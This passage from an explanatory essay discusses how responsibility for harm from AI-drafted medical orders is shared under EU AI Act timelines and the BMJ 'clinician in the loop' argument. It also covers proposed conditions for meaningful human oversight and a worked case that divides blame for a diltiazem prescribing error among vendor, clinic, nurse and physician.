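Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that most AI medical devices belong in the later group because an outside body has to assess them before sale. If the clinic were in the EU, its drafting software would probably be in that group.

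Older systems may be exempt for longer. The duties cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If a vendor first sold a model in 2027 and has not changed it since, a private clinic could buy another copy in 2029 and neither article would apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Frequent updates may bring other systems under the rules sooner, but only if they change the design significantly.

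The Commission must also decide by August 2027 which of the Act's duties it can limit where product law already gives equal protection. The candidates include Article 14 but not Article 26. Limiting Article 14 for medical devices would be hard to justify because EU medical device law has no specific duty of human oversight.

Providers and deployers already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Since July, they have not had to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An EU clinic could meet this duty and still have a nurse who does not know how the drafting software handles missing drugs.

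### From developers to doctors

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a BMJ article, argues that having clinicians oversee AI is moving responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's assessment could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the AI is right.

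The doctor in this example did not build the AI and may be unable to see how it reached its answer. Yet US, European and World Health Organization guidance all recommends that clinicians review AI output, which makes the doctor the final guarantor of the system's safety. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises a related argument by the legal scholar Nicholson Price. He cites an AI that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere. It had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease, which a doctor could hardly have discovered from one X-ray.

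The juror experiments partly support the BMJ argument, since participants, especially in the United States, judged doctors more harshly for going against an AI. But a doctor's signature does not necessarily release the developer from liability. Under the EU's product liability rules, for example, the manufacturer of a defective AI can still owe compensation after a doctor has approved its output. The BMJ argument is stronger for day-to-day work and blame than for compensation, which depends heavily on the country and the contract.

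Critics of human review differ on what should replace it. Price would give clinicians narrow, well-defined checks for now, and later have regulators test AI for use with little clinical oversight, backed by random audits. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a 2026 comment in *npj Digital Medicine* that would keep human review but set four conditions for it:

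1. knowledge of the system;
2. time to assess its output;
3. authority to challenge its recommendations;
4. practical ability to intervene.

These are also reasonable conditions for blaming a reviewer. Someone who lacks knowledge through no fault of their own has Thompson's excuse of ignorance, and someone without the time, authority or means to intervene has an excuse close to compulsion. The clinic's nurse has the authority to reject a draft and a button for doing so, but has little time and may not know how the AI treats an incomplete record.

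The four conditions do not cover gaps in a reviewer's expertise. A nurse could know the system well, have ten minutes and full authority, and still not know that diltiazem and bisoprolol interact. The conditions also need testing in practice. *From model failure to system harm* lists nearly the same four conditions and recommends testing how users respond when the AI gives wrong advice or makes no recommendation.

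### One order, four parties

Suppose an investigation into the diltiazem order finds that a hospital letter about the bisoprolol had been in a pile at the clinic for three weeks and nobody had entered it into the record. The nurse approved the draft in 50 seconds and did not refer it.

| Party | What they knew | What they could stop | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | From testing, that the AI treated an unlisted drug as one the patient did not take | Any draft for a heart drug where nobody had recently confirmed the drug list | Leaving out that safeguard, and any failure to warn the clinic |
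| Clinic | That letters were piling up and the nurse had 72 seconds per draft | The AI as a whole, or the nurse's workload | The backlog, the workload, and compensation for its own and the nurse's negligence |
| Nurse | That the record showed no beta-blocker | This order | The checks that the clinic required and allowed time for |
| Physician | That the nurse reviewed 400 drafts a day, but nothing about this order | Solo approval of heart drugs, by insisting on seeing them | Agreeing to supervise on those terms, and explaining the error to the patient |

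All four helped cause the harm, but on these facts the clinic deserves most of the blame. It knew about the backlog and the workload and could have changed them. The vendor comes next, because it knew about a weakness that no reviewer could see in a single draft. The nurse was the last person who could have stopped the order, but had little reason to. The physician could have known, even without foreseeing this order, that 72 seconds was too short for a new heart drug.

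If the bisoprolol had been on the first screen and the nurse had dismissed a warning about it, most of the blame would move to the nurse. If it had been two screens down with no warning, more would fall on the vendor for its design. If the clinic had ignored an instruction from the vendor never to use the AI with an unconfirmed drug list, the vendor's share would shrink. An investigator therefore needs a record of what the nurse's screen showed, what the vendor had disclosed and who set the workload, as well as who clicked "approve".

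Few researchers have proposed ways to settle these roles in advance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found only six that proposed governance frameworks specifying roles, escalation routes and regulatory requirements. Thompson suggests making named people responsible for finding faults in an organisation's design and changing it or recommending changes. If they neglect that job, it is clear whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the harm.

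Such overseers need independence and inside knowledge, and Thompson acknowledges that these conflict. A senior nurse who uses the drafting software every day would know about the pile of letters but would answer to the managers who bought the software. An outside auditor would be freer to criticise but might never hear about the letters. The clinic could appoint the senior nurse, pay them the same no matter how many drafts go through, and let them suspend the AI without asking a manager.
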